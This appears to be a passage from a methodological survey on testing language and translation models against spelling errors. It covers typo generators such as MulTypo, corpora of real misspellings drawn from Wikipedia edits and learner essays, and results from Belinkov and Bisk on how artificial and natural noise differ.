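Protecting numbers and names from typos makes a test somewhat less realistic, because people mistype those too. It can also exempt more words than the tester intended. Zhao and colleagues exempt any word that contains a protected string. Under such a rule, putting "ten" on the list also exempts "often", "kitten" and "written".

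Protecting some words from typos may also raise the typo rate in the others. If a 50-word problem has 10 protected words and the tester asks for typos in 10 per cent of the words, all five typos fall on the other 40, a rate of 12.5 per cent.

A more serious drawback of protecting numbers is that, under heavy noise, it can make a model look better at reading scrambled text than it is. For example, "4 obsxe fo 15 npes" still shows both numbers, so a model can multiply them and get 60 without reading any of the words. I expect this to matter most for short problems with two numbers and an obvious operation, and much less for problems with several steps or irrelevant numbers.

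Letting typos change the numbers doesn't solve this, because the answer key would again be wrong for the altered problems. A tester who cares about mistyped numbers needs a separate test, with problems that contain enough extra information to expose the error. The score would then depend on whether the model notices the conflict.

### Whether to keep, repair or drop an item

The tester should decide which items to remove before running any model, since otherwise it is tempting to remove the ones a favoured model got wrong.

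1. Compare the noisy text with the clean text. Mark every edit that touches a number, name, negation, unit or piece of code, and every edit that produced another real word.
2. Give the noisy text to people who haven't seen the clean one, and ask them for the answer and for any words they can't make out. If they reach the original answer by reading the text, keep the item. If they could have guessed it from the numbers alone, treat it as unreadable.
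3. If they give a different answer, or can't decide between two, find the edit responsible. Restore that word from the clean text and put a typo of the same kind in another word, so that the amount of noise stays the same. Then repeat the check.
4. Drop the item if the text is unreadable as a whole, if repairs keep failing, or if the question is about spelling. Remove it from the clean run as well, so that both scores cover the same questions, and report how many items went.

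A spelling checker is a poor substitute for the clean text in step 3. Zhu and colleagues built a corrector that used only the noisy text, and it restored the original word in 67 to 70 per cent of cases. Some of its wrong corrections were fluent English, which makes them harder to spot than the typos they replaced.

Checking every item by hand may take too long for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A random sample of 100 would give a rough estimate of the share that have lost the information needed to answer them. If that share is close to the drop in the model's score, the test has measured very little about how well the model reads misspelled text.

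## Generating artificial typos

How many questions pass those checks depends largely on the program that misspells them. The simplest programs shuffle letters, and the most elaborate imitate a typist's two hands. The table lists the programs roughly from least to most realistic. Each one changes every word it can in the table, but in a real test it would usually change only some of them.

| Generator | Result | Shortest word it can change |
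|---|---|---|
| None | I hide chocolate from relatives | – |
| Full scramble | I dhei ltoceahco mrfo vtsereila | 2 letters |
| Middle scramble | I hdie ctoalhcoe form rvtelaeis | 4 letters |
| Random substitution | B hxde chozolate frwm relatiqes | 1 letter |
| Random insertion | Iz hiqde chocwolate frobm relatxives | 1 letter |
| Random deletion | I hde chcolate fom relaives | 2 letters |
| Swap of inner letters | I hdie chocloate form relatvies | 4 letters |
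| Keyboard substitution | O hude chocokate frim relarives | 1 letter |

### From scrambles to keyboard slips

Belinkov and Bisk called the full scramble a particularly extreme case and included it for completeness. Every word keeps all its letters, so the scramble can show how much a model depends on letter order. A model that ignored letter order would do as well on scrambled text as on clean text.

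Randomly shuffling a word's letters sometimes leaves the word unchanged. On average, this happens to "from" once in 24 shuffles and to "of" half the time. Unless the program reshuffles these words, the text contains less noise than the tester reports.

A middle scramble is the obvious way to test the internet meme's claim on a model. It only works on words of at least four letters, and it disrupts long words far more than short ones. "Hide" has only one possible scramble, while "chocolate" has 2,519.

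Random insertion, deletion and substitution work in any alphabet and need no information about keyboard layout. Deletion is still fairly realistic, since missing a key has the same effect on any keyboard. The other two produce words like "hiqde" and "frwm", which a typist would rarely write by accident. That makes random substitution a useful control. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compares it with five edits that imitate specific typing slips: hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters, doubling a letter, hitting an extra key along with the right one, and leaving out the space between two words. If a model did equally badly with random and neighbouring letters, the realism of the substitution would hardly matter.

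Swaps are common in fast typing and easy to program, but researchers define them differently. Belinkov and Bisk made one swap per word and left the first and last letters in place, which rules out words of fewer than four letters. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, define a swap as flipping any two adjacent characters, so "from" can also become "rfom". People read a word much more slowly when the swap is at the beginning than when it is inside, so two papers can report the same number of swaps but use texts of different difficulty. Swaps suit tests that need mild noise without removing any letters.

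A keyboard substitution can change even a one-letter word, but the generator needs the right keyboard layout. Peters and Martins used separate layouts for German, French and Korean. The key to the right of "a" is "z" on a French keyboard and "s" on an English one. Belinkov and Bisk expected this noise to be much easier than scrambling because most of the word stays intact, though they noted that the new letter can break the patterns a system has learned. Keyboard substitution is the natural choice for predicting how well a model will perform on typed questions, at least if the users type on physical keyboards.

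### MulTypo step by step

MulTypo, the generator that Zhao and colleagues built, combines all four edits with rules from research on typing. They have released it as a Python package. The user supplies a text and a typo rate, and the program multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos. It then adds them one at a time:

1. **Choose a word.** A word's chance is proportional to the square root of its length, since longer words attract more typos. If the program lands on a one-letter word or a protected one, it chooses again.
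2. **Choose a position.** The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
3. **Choose an edit.** Insertion has a 15.25 per cent chance. Replacement, deletion and transposition have 28.25 per cent each.
4. **Make the edit.** A replacement or insertion uses the key directly to the left or right on that language's keyboard. A transposition exchanges two letters only if different hands type them. If the edit is impossible or would leave the word unchanged, the program tries another kind of edit on the same word.
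5. **Halve the word's weight.** Then start again, until the text has enough typos or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

With a typo rate of 40 per cent, the sentence about chocolate gets two typos. The last column is for the case where the first one fell in "chocolate".

| Word | Letters | Starting weight | Chance of the first typo | Chance of the second typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
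| hide | 4 | 2 | 20% | 23.5% |
| chocolate | 9 | 3 | 30% | 17.6% |
| from | 4 | 2 | 20% | 23.5% |
| relatives | 9 | 3 | 30% | 35.3% |

"I" has a weight but can't receive a typo, so only the weights of the other four words count. They add up to 10, so the chance that "chocolate" gets the typo is 3 out of 10. After it gets one, its weight drops to 1.5 and the total to 8.5, so its chance of getting another is 1.5 out of 8.5.

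Making a word's chance of a typo proportional to the square root of its length keeps long words from getting nearly all the typos. "Chocolate" is 1.5 times as likely as "from" to get the first one, but would be 2.25 times as likely if the chance were proportional to length.

Within "chocolate", the final "e" has a 16.7 per cent chance of being chosen and the "h" only 8.3 per cent. Suppose the program chooses to replace the "l". The key to its right is a semicolon, which MulTypo doesn't use, so the program substitutes the "k" to its left and the word becomes "chocokate". Suppose the second typo is a transposition in "from". A touch typist types "f" and "r" with the left hand and "o" and "m" with the right, so the program can swap only the "r" and the "o". The sentence becomes "I hide chocokate form relatives".

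The rule about hands reflects a common explanation of transpositions, that one hand gets ahead of the other. It allows "teh" for "the", because the right hand types "h" and the left types "e". For other languages, Zhao and colleagues divide the keyboard down the middle in the same way. People who type with two fingers may well make different transpositions, which the rule doesn't cover.

MulTypo never chooses a word's first letter for a typo because typists rarely get that letter wrong. Leaving first letters intact also makes the text easier to read, but placing typos more often in last letters makes it harder.

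Halving the weight makes it less likely that both typos end up in the same word, but in this sentence it still happens about 15 per cent of the time, leaving one of the five words altered instead of two. MulTypo's typo rate is therefore the number of typos per word, which can be higher than the share of words altered.

### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues asked people to compare MulTypo with a plain generator that makes the same four edits but ignores the keyboard layout. For each language, they took 30 sentences from a translation benchmark and added typos to half with MulTypo and to the other half with the plain generator. Each half had five sentences at a typo rate of 10 per cent, five at 40 per cent and five at 70 per cent. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural.

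| Language | Natural with MulTypo (out of 15) | Natural with the plain generator (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

The paper's text refers to seven languages, but its full table of ratings and its table of participants both list twelve. MulTypo scored significantly higher than the plain generator in eleven of them. In Arabic it scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

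The English result is clear, but the instructions to raters probably helped MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes people could realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors involving adjacent keys as an example. The use of adjacent keys is one of the main differences between the two programs, so the raters knew what to look for. The raters also saw no sentences with real typing errors, so we don't know whether those would have scored higher than MulTypo's.

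The Armenian and Georgian ratings are weaker evidence. All 28 English raters were native or near-native speakers, but eight of the 15 Armenian raters and nine of the 15 Georgian raters were not. In every language, sentences with more typos looked less natural. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and again found no significant advantage in Arabic.

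A typo can look natural and still destroy the question. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, checked this for 45 English prompts from six benchmarks, with MulTypo typos at each of the three rates. Two members of the team compared each misspelled prompt with the original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed if it kept both its meaning and the information needed for the task:

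| Typo rate | Prompts that passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 76.7% |
| 70% | 63.3% |

Even at the lowest rate, about one prompt in eight failed, although MulTypo protects numbers from typos. The failure rate may be higher for readers who see only the typos, because the raters could check the clean version to see what each word was meant to be. The sample is small, however. In another sample, whose prompts also imitated the grammar of second-language English speakers, 91.7 per cent passed at the lowest rate. Liu and colleagues regard a typo rate of 70 per cent as a severe stress test rather than everyday typing.

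### When a key press is not a character

MulTypo treats each keystroke as one character. But Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks. Typing 감 (gam), for example, takes three keys: ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m). Swapping two blocks would thus imitate a slip involving several keys. Peters and Martins avoid this by splitting Korean text into jamo before they add typos.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) built generators for five kinds of Korean typing error. Hitting the key next to ㅏ turns 감 into 검, and leaving out the ㅁ turns 감 into 가. Both results are well-formed syllables, so only the context reveals the error. Repeating a letter or typing letters in the wrong order can leave stray jamo (individual letters) outside any syllable. The fifth kind is a missing space.

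In their example of a wrong order, 감 becomes ㄱㅁㅏ, three loose letters. A real Korean keyboard program would join the last two into the block 마 and leave only ㄱ loose, so this generator makes the text look more broken than the actual typing mistake would.

To see whether people make these kinds of error, Lee and Lee compared them with a Korean collection of 729,755 real errors from typing and voice input. The five kinds covered 96.2 per cent of them. The shares for typing alone were:

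| Kind of error | Share of typing errors |
|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% |
| Wrong letter | 39.5% |
| Missing final letter of a syllable | 19.6% |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% |
| Letters in the wrong order | 3.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one error can belong to several kinds. They are good evidence that the five kinds occur, but Lee and Lee's test doesn't reproduce the proportions. It applies each kind separately at the same five rates, so it tests letters in the wrong order as much as missing spaces, which are eleven times as common.

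Typing Chinese involves an extra step. Most people type a word's sound in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, then choose the word from a list offered by a program called an input method editor (IME). They can misspell the pinyin or choose the wrong word. For this reason, MulTypo doesn't support Chinese.

*READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked people to retype the questions and sentences of four Chinese benchmarks instead of generating typos with a program. Three people typed each item, each with a different IME. They had to type at about 40 characters a minute and weren't allowed to correct anything.

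In a sample of 240 typed items, 56 per cent of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44 per cent from typing the wrong pinyin. One person retyping a question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church entered "re" instead of "er", which turned "second" into "geothermal". Another typed only the initials "yjl" for a phrase meaning "must do one's best" and got "drug dosage", which has the same initials. Such abbreviations occurred in 31 per cent of cases.

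Si and colleagues then showed two other people 160 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair had these typing errors, and the other had errors made by a program that replaced characters with others of the same sound. The raters found the typed version more plausible 87.5 per cent of the time. The program often changed one character in the middle of a word, whereas people choose whole words from the list and so tend to get whole words wrong.

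The errors in READIN count as natural noise because people made them, but the conditions were designed to provoke errors. On average, the typed text differed from the original by 17 to 19 edits per 100 characters. Someone free to correct a message before sending it would probably leave far fewer errors.

Japanese typists also enter sounds in Latin letters, which an IME converts into phonetic characters and then, where appropriate, into Chinese-derived characters called kanji. One wrong key can therefore change several characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this conversion in a program. They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions, 128 from each of three Japanese benchmarks. They applied each type of error to 10 per cent of the characters or words it could affect, and left the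 answer choices unchanged.

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% |
| Two keys exchanged | "sanka" typed as "sanak": 参加 (participation) becomes 三亜k (nonsense) | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | "noseru" typed as "nosetu": 乗せる (place on) becomes の節 (phrase) | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 (participation) becomes 酸化 (oxidation) | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" becomes みねcらft | 60.9% |
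| Wide letters or digits | "AI" becomes "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

Typos from pressing wrong keys lowered the average model's score by about 26 of the 384 questions, while replacing words with homophones lowered it by fewer than two. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the surrounding text usually contains enough information to make up for a wrong word. In one question, "as of 2024" became "2024 original sin", and a model still correctly identified the Nintendo console with an eight-button controller.

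Another possible reason is that the program had little to change. It chose words with the same sound from a fixed list, and the last two errors in the table apply only to English words, Latin letters or digits. Many questions may therefore have stayed the same. On the commonsense benchmark, six of the eleven models scored the same with same-sound errors as without them, which fits this explanation.

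The two harmful errors are also less realistic than the examples suggest. The program could replace a consonant with any other consonant, not just one from a neighbouring key. It changed "tango" (word) to "hango", for example, though "t" and "h" are not next to each other. It could also swap letters from different parts of a word. A typist who sees 三亜k on the screen will usually notice and retype it, while 酸化 looks normal, so the errors that did most harm may be among the least likely to reach a model.

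### What the generators leave out

None of these generators simulates which errors a typist would notice and correct. A model receives only the errors left uncorrected, and software has often changed those too. If someone typing "hide" on a phone enters "hude", autocorrect may restore the intended word or turn the typo into a real-word error such as "dude". Zhao and colleagues list autocorrect and phone keyboards among the things MulTypo doesn't cover, and Si and colleagues didn't collect errors from phones or tablets.

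People also mistype differently on a touchscreen. *KeySense* (2026) describes a typo generator for people who type with all ten fingers on a touchscreen. It simulates a finger landing slightly off the centre of the intended key. If the finger lands nearer another key, the generator types the wrong letter, and if it lands between keys, the generator omits the letter. It also adds extra taps and draws on errors that people made in a study. The simulated finger can miss in any direction, whereas MulTypo only chooses keys to the left or right. *KeySense* uses the generator to train a program that works out the intended word, but a tester could use the same method to add typos to a benchmark.

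Spaces and double letters also get little attention. MulTypo has no separate edit for leaving out a space, though nearly half of the Korean typing errors involved one. Its insertions also can't double a letter, because they come from neighbouring keys. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* covers both, so these gaps are specific to particular programs and would be easy to fill.

Errors made by people who don't know how to spell a word are much harder to generate. Someone might write "relitives" because the sound of the unstressed vowel doesn't show which letter is right. Replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key can't produce this error, because "a" and "i" are far apart on the keyboard. Replacing a random letter in "relatives" with a different random letter would produce it once in 225 attempts on average, as often as "relxtives".

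## Collecting real spelling errors

Researchers can take misspellings like "relitives" from people's writing. They also need to know which word the writer meant, so they look for text that somebody has already corrected, or correct it themselves.

### Edit histories

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its articles. If one version has "Algebre linéaire" and the next has "Algèbre linéaire", a program that compares them finds both the error and its correction. Nelken and Yamangil used this method as early as 2008 in *Mining Wikipedia’s Article Revision History for Training Computational Linguistics Algorithms*.

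Max and Wisniewski (2010), in *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia's Revision History*, built a corpus called WiCoPaCo from the edits to French Wikipedia. Their program ignored edits by bots and kept replacements of up to seven words. It dropped edits that changed only punctuation or capitals, and those that left too little of the original sentence. The remaining 408,816 edits included many that had nothing to do with spelling. Some changed the meaning, and some were vandalism, such as replacing "la paix" (peace) with "l'apéro" (pre-dinner drinks) in a sentence about promoting justice and solidarity.

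To separate out the spelling errors, they kept only replacements of one word by another. They excluded digits, nearly all number words, and words with more than one capital letter. Then they ran a spelling checker on the word before and after the edit:

| Before | After | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Not a word | A word | Kept it if the two were at most five edits apart |
| A word | A different word | Kept it as a real-word error if the two were at most three edits apart |
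| Either | Not a word | Discarded it |

This produced 72,493 misspellings that aren't words and 74,100 real-word errors. The limits on edit distance remove most rewordings and vandalism, but they can miss changes from one short word to another. "Chat" (cat) and "chien" (dog) are three character edits apart, so replacing one with the other to correct a fact would be counted as a spelling correction.

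Some of the other entries are also barely errors. In *Recueil et analyse d'un corpus écologique de corrections orthographiques*, Wisniewski, Max and Yvon (2010) report that 32.4 per cent of the non-word corrections only add, remove or change an accent. They attribute most of these to writers who don't know the rule for accents on capitals or can't easily type the letter. At least 3 per cent of corrections replace a spelling that France's 1990 reform allows, such as "évènement", with the older "événement". Wisniewski and colleagues also suspect that people who edit Wikipedia are better educated and more used to computers than French writers in general.

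In *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, Zesch (2012) wanted only real-word errors, in English and German, and filtered much more strictly. The two versions of a sentence had to differ in only one word. Both words had to be common, and they couldn't be forms of the same word ("car" and "cars") or close in meaning ("house" and "hut"). Zesch also excluded names, numbers and common grammatical words.

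Even then, Zesch had to check the results by hand. One vandal had changed "comedy parts" to "comedy farts". Another editor, apparently in good faith, had changed "50 times their own weight" to "50 times their own wait". A program that treats the later version as correct would record "weight" as a misspelling of "wait". After these checks, 466 English errors and 200 German ones remained from a sample of five million English and German revisions.

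Max and Wisniewski suggest an easier safeguard, keeping a correction only if it is significantly more frequent than the reverse change. That should catch "weight" and "wait", but it needs enough examples of each pair to compare.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used simpler rules to collect typos in six languages. They paired words that Wikipedia editors had removed with words that editors had added if the two were one Levenshtein edit apart and each had at least two characters and no special characters. Their collection, WikiTypo, comes from 320,000 Wikipedia pages. The number of typos ranges from 3,300 in Hindi to 15,000 in German, with 9,370 in English.

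This rule leaves out every swap of letters, such as "nosie" for "noise", because Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits. It also lets in grammatical changes. One of the German examples replaces "hören" (hear) with "hörten" (heard), which may have been a correction of the tense.

Masato Hagiwara and Masato Mita released the GitHub Typo Corpus in 2019. Programmers use GitHub to store code and documentation, and they describe each change they make. Hagiwara and Mita searched these descriptions for the word "typo" and collected more than 350,000 edits in over 15 languages. A programmer's own label is better evidence of a spelling correction than a small edit distance, but much of the text is technical.

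All these collections lack the errors that writers fixed before saving and the errors that nobody noticed afterwards. Real-word errors are the easiest to overlook, so edit histories probably contain too few of them.

### Corrected essays

Annotators check each learner essay for errors, so finding a mistake doesn't depend on a passing reader noticing it. MERLIN contains texts by learners of German and other languages, and CzeSL contains essays by learners of Czech.

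Learners' errors can be very different from typing slips. Belinkov and Bisk list some that the Czech annotators found, including confusion between "z" and "s" or "g" and "k", wrong inflections and colloquial forms. One learner wrote "matke" instead of "matce", a form of the word for "mother", without changing the "k" to "c" as this ending requires.

Annotators of learners' writing usually correct grammar and word choice as well as spelling, so a tester who wants only spelling errors has to separate them from the other corrections. Learners' mistakes also depend on their first language and proficiency, so they are a poor guide to the mistakes a native speaker would make when typing into a chatbot.

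### Posts and comments

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. To find noisy text, they looked for unusual comments. Each comment needed a line to which a language model trained on clean text assigned a lower probability than to 99 per cent of that text. English and French comments also had to contain at least one word missing from a large collection of clean text. They then discarded the most extreme comments, some of which were pictures made of characters, and sent 15,000 comments per language to professional translators. After removing poor translations, they had about 1,000 test sentences for each of four language pairs.

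The MTNT comments contain spelling errors, but also slang, emojis, dialect, swearing and words from other languages. Nobody corrected the originals. If a system translates a comment badly, the cause could be a typo or an abbreviation such as "smh" (shaking my head).

MultiLexNorm pairs social media posts, mainly from Twitter, with versions that people corrected by hand. It covers 13 languages, and the English part that Peters and Martins used has 1,967 sentences. Many of the changes go beyond fixing misspellings, such as turning "u" into "you". Unlike MTNT, it has no translations.

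### Putting recorded misspellings into clean text

Belinkov and Bisk had translations of clean text and separate collections of errors. They combined the two by lookup-table injection:

1. Take a collection of corrected errors and list, for each correct word, the misspellings that people wrote for it. Use only errors where one word replaces one word.
2. Go through the clean text and look up each word in the list.
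3. If the word has one misspelling, put that in its place. If it has several, choose one at random, with an equal chance for each.
4. If the word isn't in the list, leave it alone.
5. Keep the original translation as the correct answer.

The French list came from WiCoPaCo, the German one from Zesch's errors and MERLIN, and the Czech one from learner essays.

| Language | Words in the list | Misspellings per word | Share of test words replaced |
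|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% |
| German | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Czech | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% |

The French list has nearly 50 times as many words as the German one but covers about the same share of the text, because a few common words make up much of any text. Among words of more than four letters, the share falls to 25 per cent in German and 32 per cent in Czech. Most long words in those two languages therefore stay correctly spelled, and these words often carry the information that a translation needs.

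The French list also seems to contain more than spelling errors. Multiplying its figures gives about 176,000 misspellings, but the spelling part of WiCoPaCo had only 146,593 entries in 2010, including repeats. Belinkov and Bisk must have used a later, larger release or included edits that weren't spelling corrections.

Choosing among misspellings with equal probability creates another distortion. Suppose an English collection contains these errors:

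| Correct word | Recorded misspellings |
|---|---|
| from | "form" 90 times, "fom" 9 times, "frmo" once |
| relatives | "relitives" once |
| I, hide, chocolate | none |

The program could turn "I hide chocolate from relatives" into "I hide chocolate frmo relitives". When it misspells "from", it picks "frmo" a third of the time, although "frmo" makes up only one in a hundred of the recorded errors for that word. This mismatch could be large with real collections. Wisniewski and colleagues found that a few real-word corrections in WiCoPaCo are very frequent, while many occur only once or twice. Drawing misspellings in proportion to their counts would be an easy improvement.

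Such a list would still not show how often people spell a word correctly. The program replaces "relatives" with "relitives" every time, even if only one writer in a thousand makes that mistake. The 41 per cent for French measures how many words the list covers, not how often French writers make errors.

The program also ignores context, so it can put a real misspelling in a sentence where a person might never have made it. For example, people who write "she walked passed the shop" have confused "passed" with "past". Once that error is on the list, the program can turn "in the past" into "in the passed", which hardly anyone would write.

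Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues aimed to replace 20 per cent of the words in each sentence, up to a maximum of four, rather than every word they could. The English items in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average 27 words, so the maximum kept the actual share to 14 per cent.

They could not use the list for WikiANN, which tests whether models can find names of people, places and organisations. Some of its items are only two or three words long, and most of the words are names, which rarely appear in WikiTypo. They instead used a program that imitates keyboard slips. Although the paper's title refers to "real-world noisy data", one of its three benchmarks therefore uses artificial noise.

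### KaziText

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, took a statistical approach. Their program, KaziText, measures how often a group of writers makes each kind of error and then generates new errors at similar rates. It has eight kinds:

| Kind of error | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Accents | Leaving out some or all accents |
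| Capitals | Changing a capital to a small letter, or the reverse |
| Spelling | "wrong" becomes "worng", "break" becomes "brake" |
| Beginnings and endings | "bid" becomes "forbid", "do" becomes "doing" |
| Punctuation | Adding, removing or replacing a mark |
| Spaces | Adding or removing a space |
| Word order | Rearranging neighbouring words |
| Other common changes | "the" becomes "a", "a lot of" becomes "many" |

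KaziText takes its error probabilities from corrected texts, mostly learner essays, in English, Czech, German and Russian. These collections list the words an annotator changed in each sentence and the corrections. KaziText counts the changes of each kind and stores the resulting probabilities in a profile for each group of writers. Czech, for example, has separate profiles for native-speaker pupils, native speakers in web discussions, second-language learners, and Romani children and teenagers.

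Errors tend to cluster, so KaziText measures how much the error rate varies between sentences, draws a rate for each new sentence, and adds errors at that rate. Some sentences come out nearly clean while others have several mistakes, a variation that a lookup table doesn't reproduce.

The tester can choose the overall amount of noise, and KaziText scales the probabilities to match. In the corrected texts, Czech learners made errors in 22.1 per cent of words and native-speaker pupils in 5.8 per cent. Scaling the learner profile down to 5.8 per cent would match the pupils' error rate but keep the learners' mixture of errors.

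For a spelling-noise test, the tester should turn off changes to word order and the other common changes, because they alter the wording. The tester should probably also turn off changes to the beginnings and endings of words, since replacing "bid" with "forbid" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The profiles are limited by the corpora behind them. The English learner data has about 128,000 sentences, but the native-speaker data has only 988. KaziText's errors are also artificial, so an individual misspelling may be one that nobody has ever made, even if the overall error rates are realistic. Lookup-table injection uses real misspellings, but its overall error rates may be unrealistic.

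### How often people make errors

| English text | What counts as an error | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Spelling errors | 0.21 |
| Reddit comments in MTNT | Spelling errors | 2.18 |
| Social media posts in MultiLexNorm | Non-standard words | 6.9 |
| Essays by native-speaker students | Errors of any kind, including grammar | 4.7 |
| Learners' texts from Write & Improve | Errors of any kind, including grammar | 11.7 |

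"Words" in this table also includes punctuation marks. Michel and Neubig got the first two figures using the writing assistant Grammarly. The student and learner figures are from Náplava and colleagues. Write & Improve is a website that gives English learners feedback on their writing.

The table's figure for students is about twice the figure for Reddit users, but the two aren't directly comparable. The student figure includes missing commas and wrong prepositions, so the students' rate of spelling errors alone must be lower. The Reddit figure is probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because Michel and Neubig selected comments that looked unusual.

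A measured spelling error rate can depend more on the counting method than on the text. Michel and Neubig counted French spelling errors with Microsoft Word's spelling checker, which seems to count names as errors. They found 2.8 errors per 100 words in professional news articles and 1.7 in online news discussions.

Even so, lookup-table injection adds far more errors than people make. At MTNT's misspelling rate, a 50-word message would contain about one misspelling, while the French list would change about 20 of its words.

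### Noisy text, clean text and a correct answer

To measure the effect of real errors directly, a tester needs the original text, a corrected version, and a correct answer that applies to both. MTNT has no corrected versions, so a tester can't separate the effect of bad spelling from that of slang or an unfamiliar subject. With MultiLexNorm, which lacks correct answers, a tester can measure how much the errors change a translation, but it is much harder to tell whether they make it worse.

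In 2021, Náplava and colleagues released a corpus of 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into the translation website reverso.net, with manual corrections and English translations. Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no translation corpus combined real errors, corrections and translations. This one does, though it is small and covers only one language pair.

RoCS-MT, a 2023 collection of non-standard English from online discussions, also has all three parts. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, explain that RoCS-MT's creators first rewrote the posts in standard English and then had translators work from the rewritten versions. This makes the translations more consistent, but if the person rewriting a post misunderstood a typo, the "correct" translation will contain the same mistake.

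For other tasks, a tester can ask people to retype the questions from a benchmark that already has answers, as Si and colleagues did for READIN. This provides all three parts for any benchmark, though the errors may differ from those people make in their own writing.

People also disagree about how to translate informal writing. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the translation instructions for four collections of online text. The French collection PFSMB keeps repeated letters, so "ouiii" becomes "yesss", while RoCS-MT removes them. Keeping the extra letters could therefore raise a translation's score on one collection and lower it on the other. All four collections do, however, correct ordinary spelling errors in the translation.

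## Why artificial and real errors give different results

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on real and artificial spelling errors. The real ones seemed to do much less harm, largely because the test texts contained fewer of them. They also found that training a system on artificial errors hardly helped it with real ones. This has more to do with the kinds of error people make than with the number of errors.

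### Three translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. They used char2char, which reads single characters, Nematus, which reads subword tokens, and charCNN, which builds a representation of each word from its characters. All three had learned from clean text only. On the German test set of about 1,400 sentences, their BLEU scores were:

| System | Clean | Natural errors | Swap | Keyboard substitution | Full scramble |
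|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors did the least damage to all three systems. The same was true in Czech and French, where only charCNN was tested. Fully scrambling the letters in words ruined almost all of the translation.

A native German speaker who had never seen the Cambridge meme translated a German version of it without trouble. Nematus copied most of the scrambled German words into its output, and charCNN produced a sentence about crude oil, recycling and a cool cap.

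### Training on one kind of noise

To find out whether practice helps, Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN on misspelled versions of its training talks. Some versions had one kind of noise throughout. In the mixed versions, a program picked a kind at random for each sentence. The German results include these:

| Training text | Clean test | Full scramble | Keyboard substitution | Natural errors |
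|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard substitution | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Scramble and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on scrambled words made the system almost as good at translating scrambled German as clean German. But training on artificial noise alone made little difference to how well systems translated natural errors. Those systems scored between 13.4 and 15.6 on natural errors, compared with 14.0 for the system trained on clean text. In Czech, training on artificial noise slightly lowered the score. The natural test was the same each time, so unequal amounts of noise in the test can't explain this result.

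The filters in charCNN suggest one reason for the difference. The system has 1,000 of them, each detecting patterns in six neighbouring characters. After training on scrambled words, each filter gave nearly equal weight to all six positions, so the system largely ignored letter order. This helps with scrambled words, but not with missing or wrong letters. On keyboard substitutions, this system did worse than the one trained on clean text.

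The score of 34.59 after training on natural errors does not show that the model can handle unfamiliar misspellings, because the misspellings in the training and test talks came from the same list. That list had only 1,344 German words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The program replaced 37 per cent of the four million training words, so each misspelling appeared more than 400 times on average. With that many examples, the model can learn "Trozdem" (for "Trotzdem", "nevertheless") as it would any other word.

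Belinkov and Bisk found that adding artificial noise to both the training and test talks raised the share of test words that the system had never seen, while adding natural errors left that share about the same as with clean text. The system had therefore already seen most of the natural misspellings in the test, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

The list probably also explains why this system lost nine points on clean text. The program replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the system hardly ever saw the correct spellings of some very common words.

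### The errors in the German list

Belinkov and Bisk then sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand:

| Kind | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 34% | "Tud" for "Tut", "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" |
| Missing letter | 32% | "sebst" for "selbst", "Babysiter" for "Babysitter" |
| Everything else | 34% | "Eltren" for "Eltern", wrong verb endings, extra letters |

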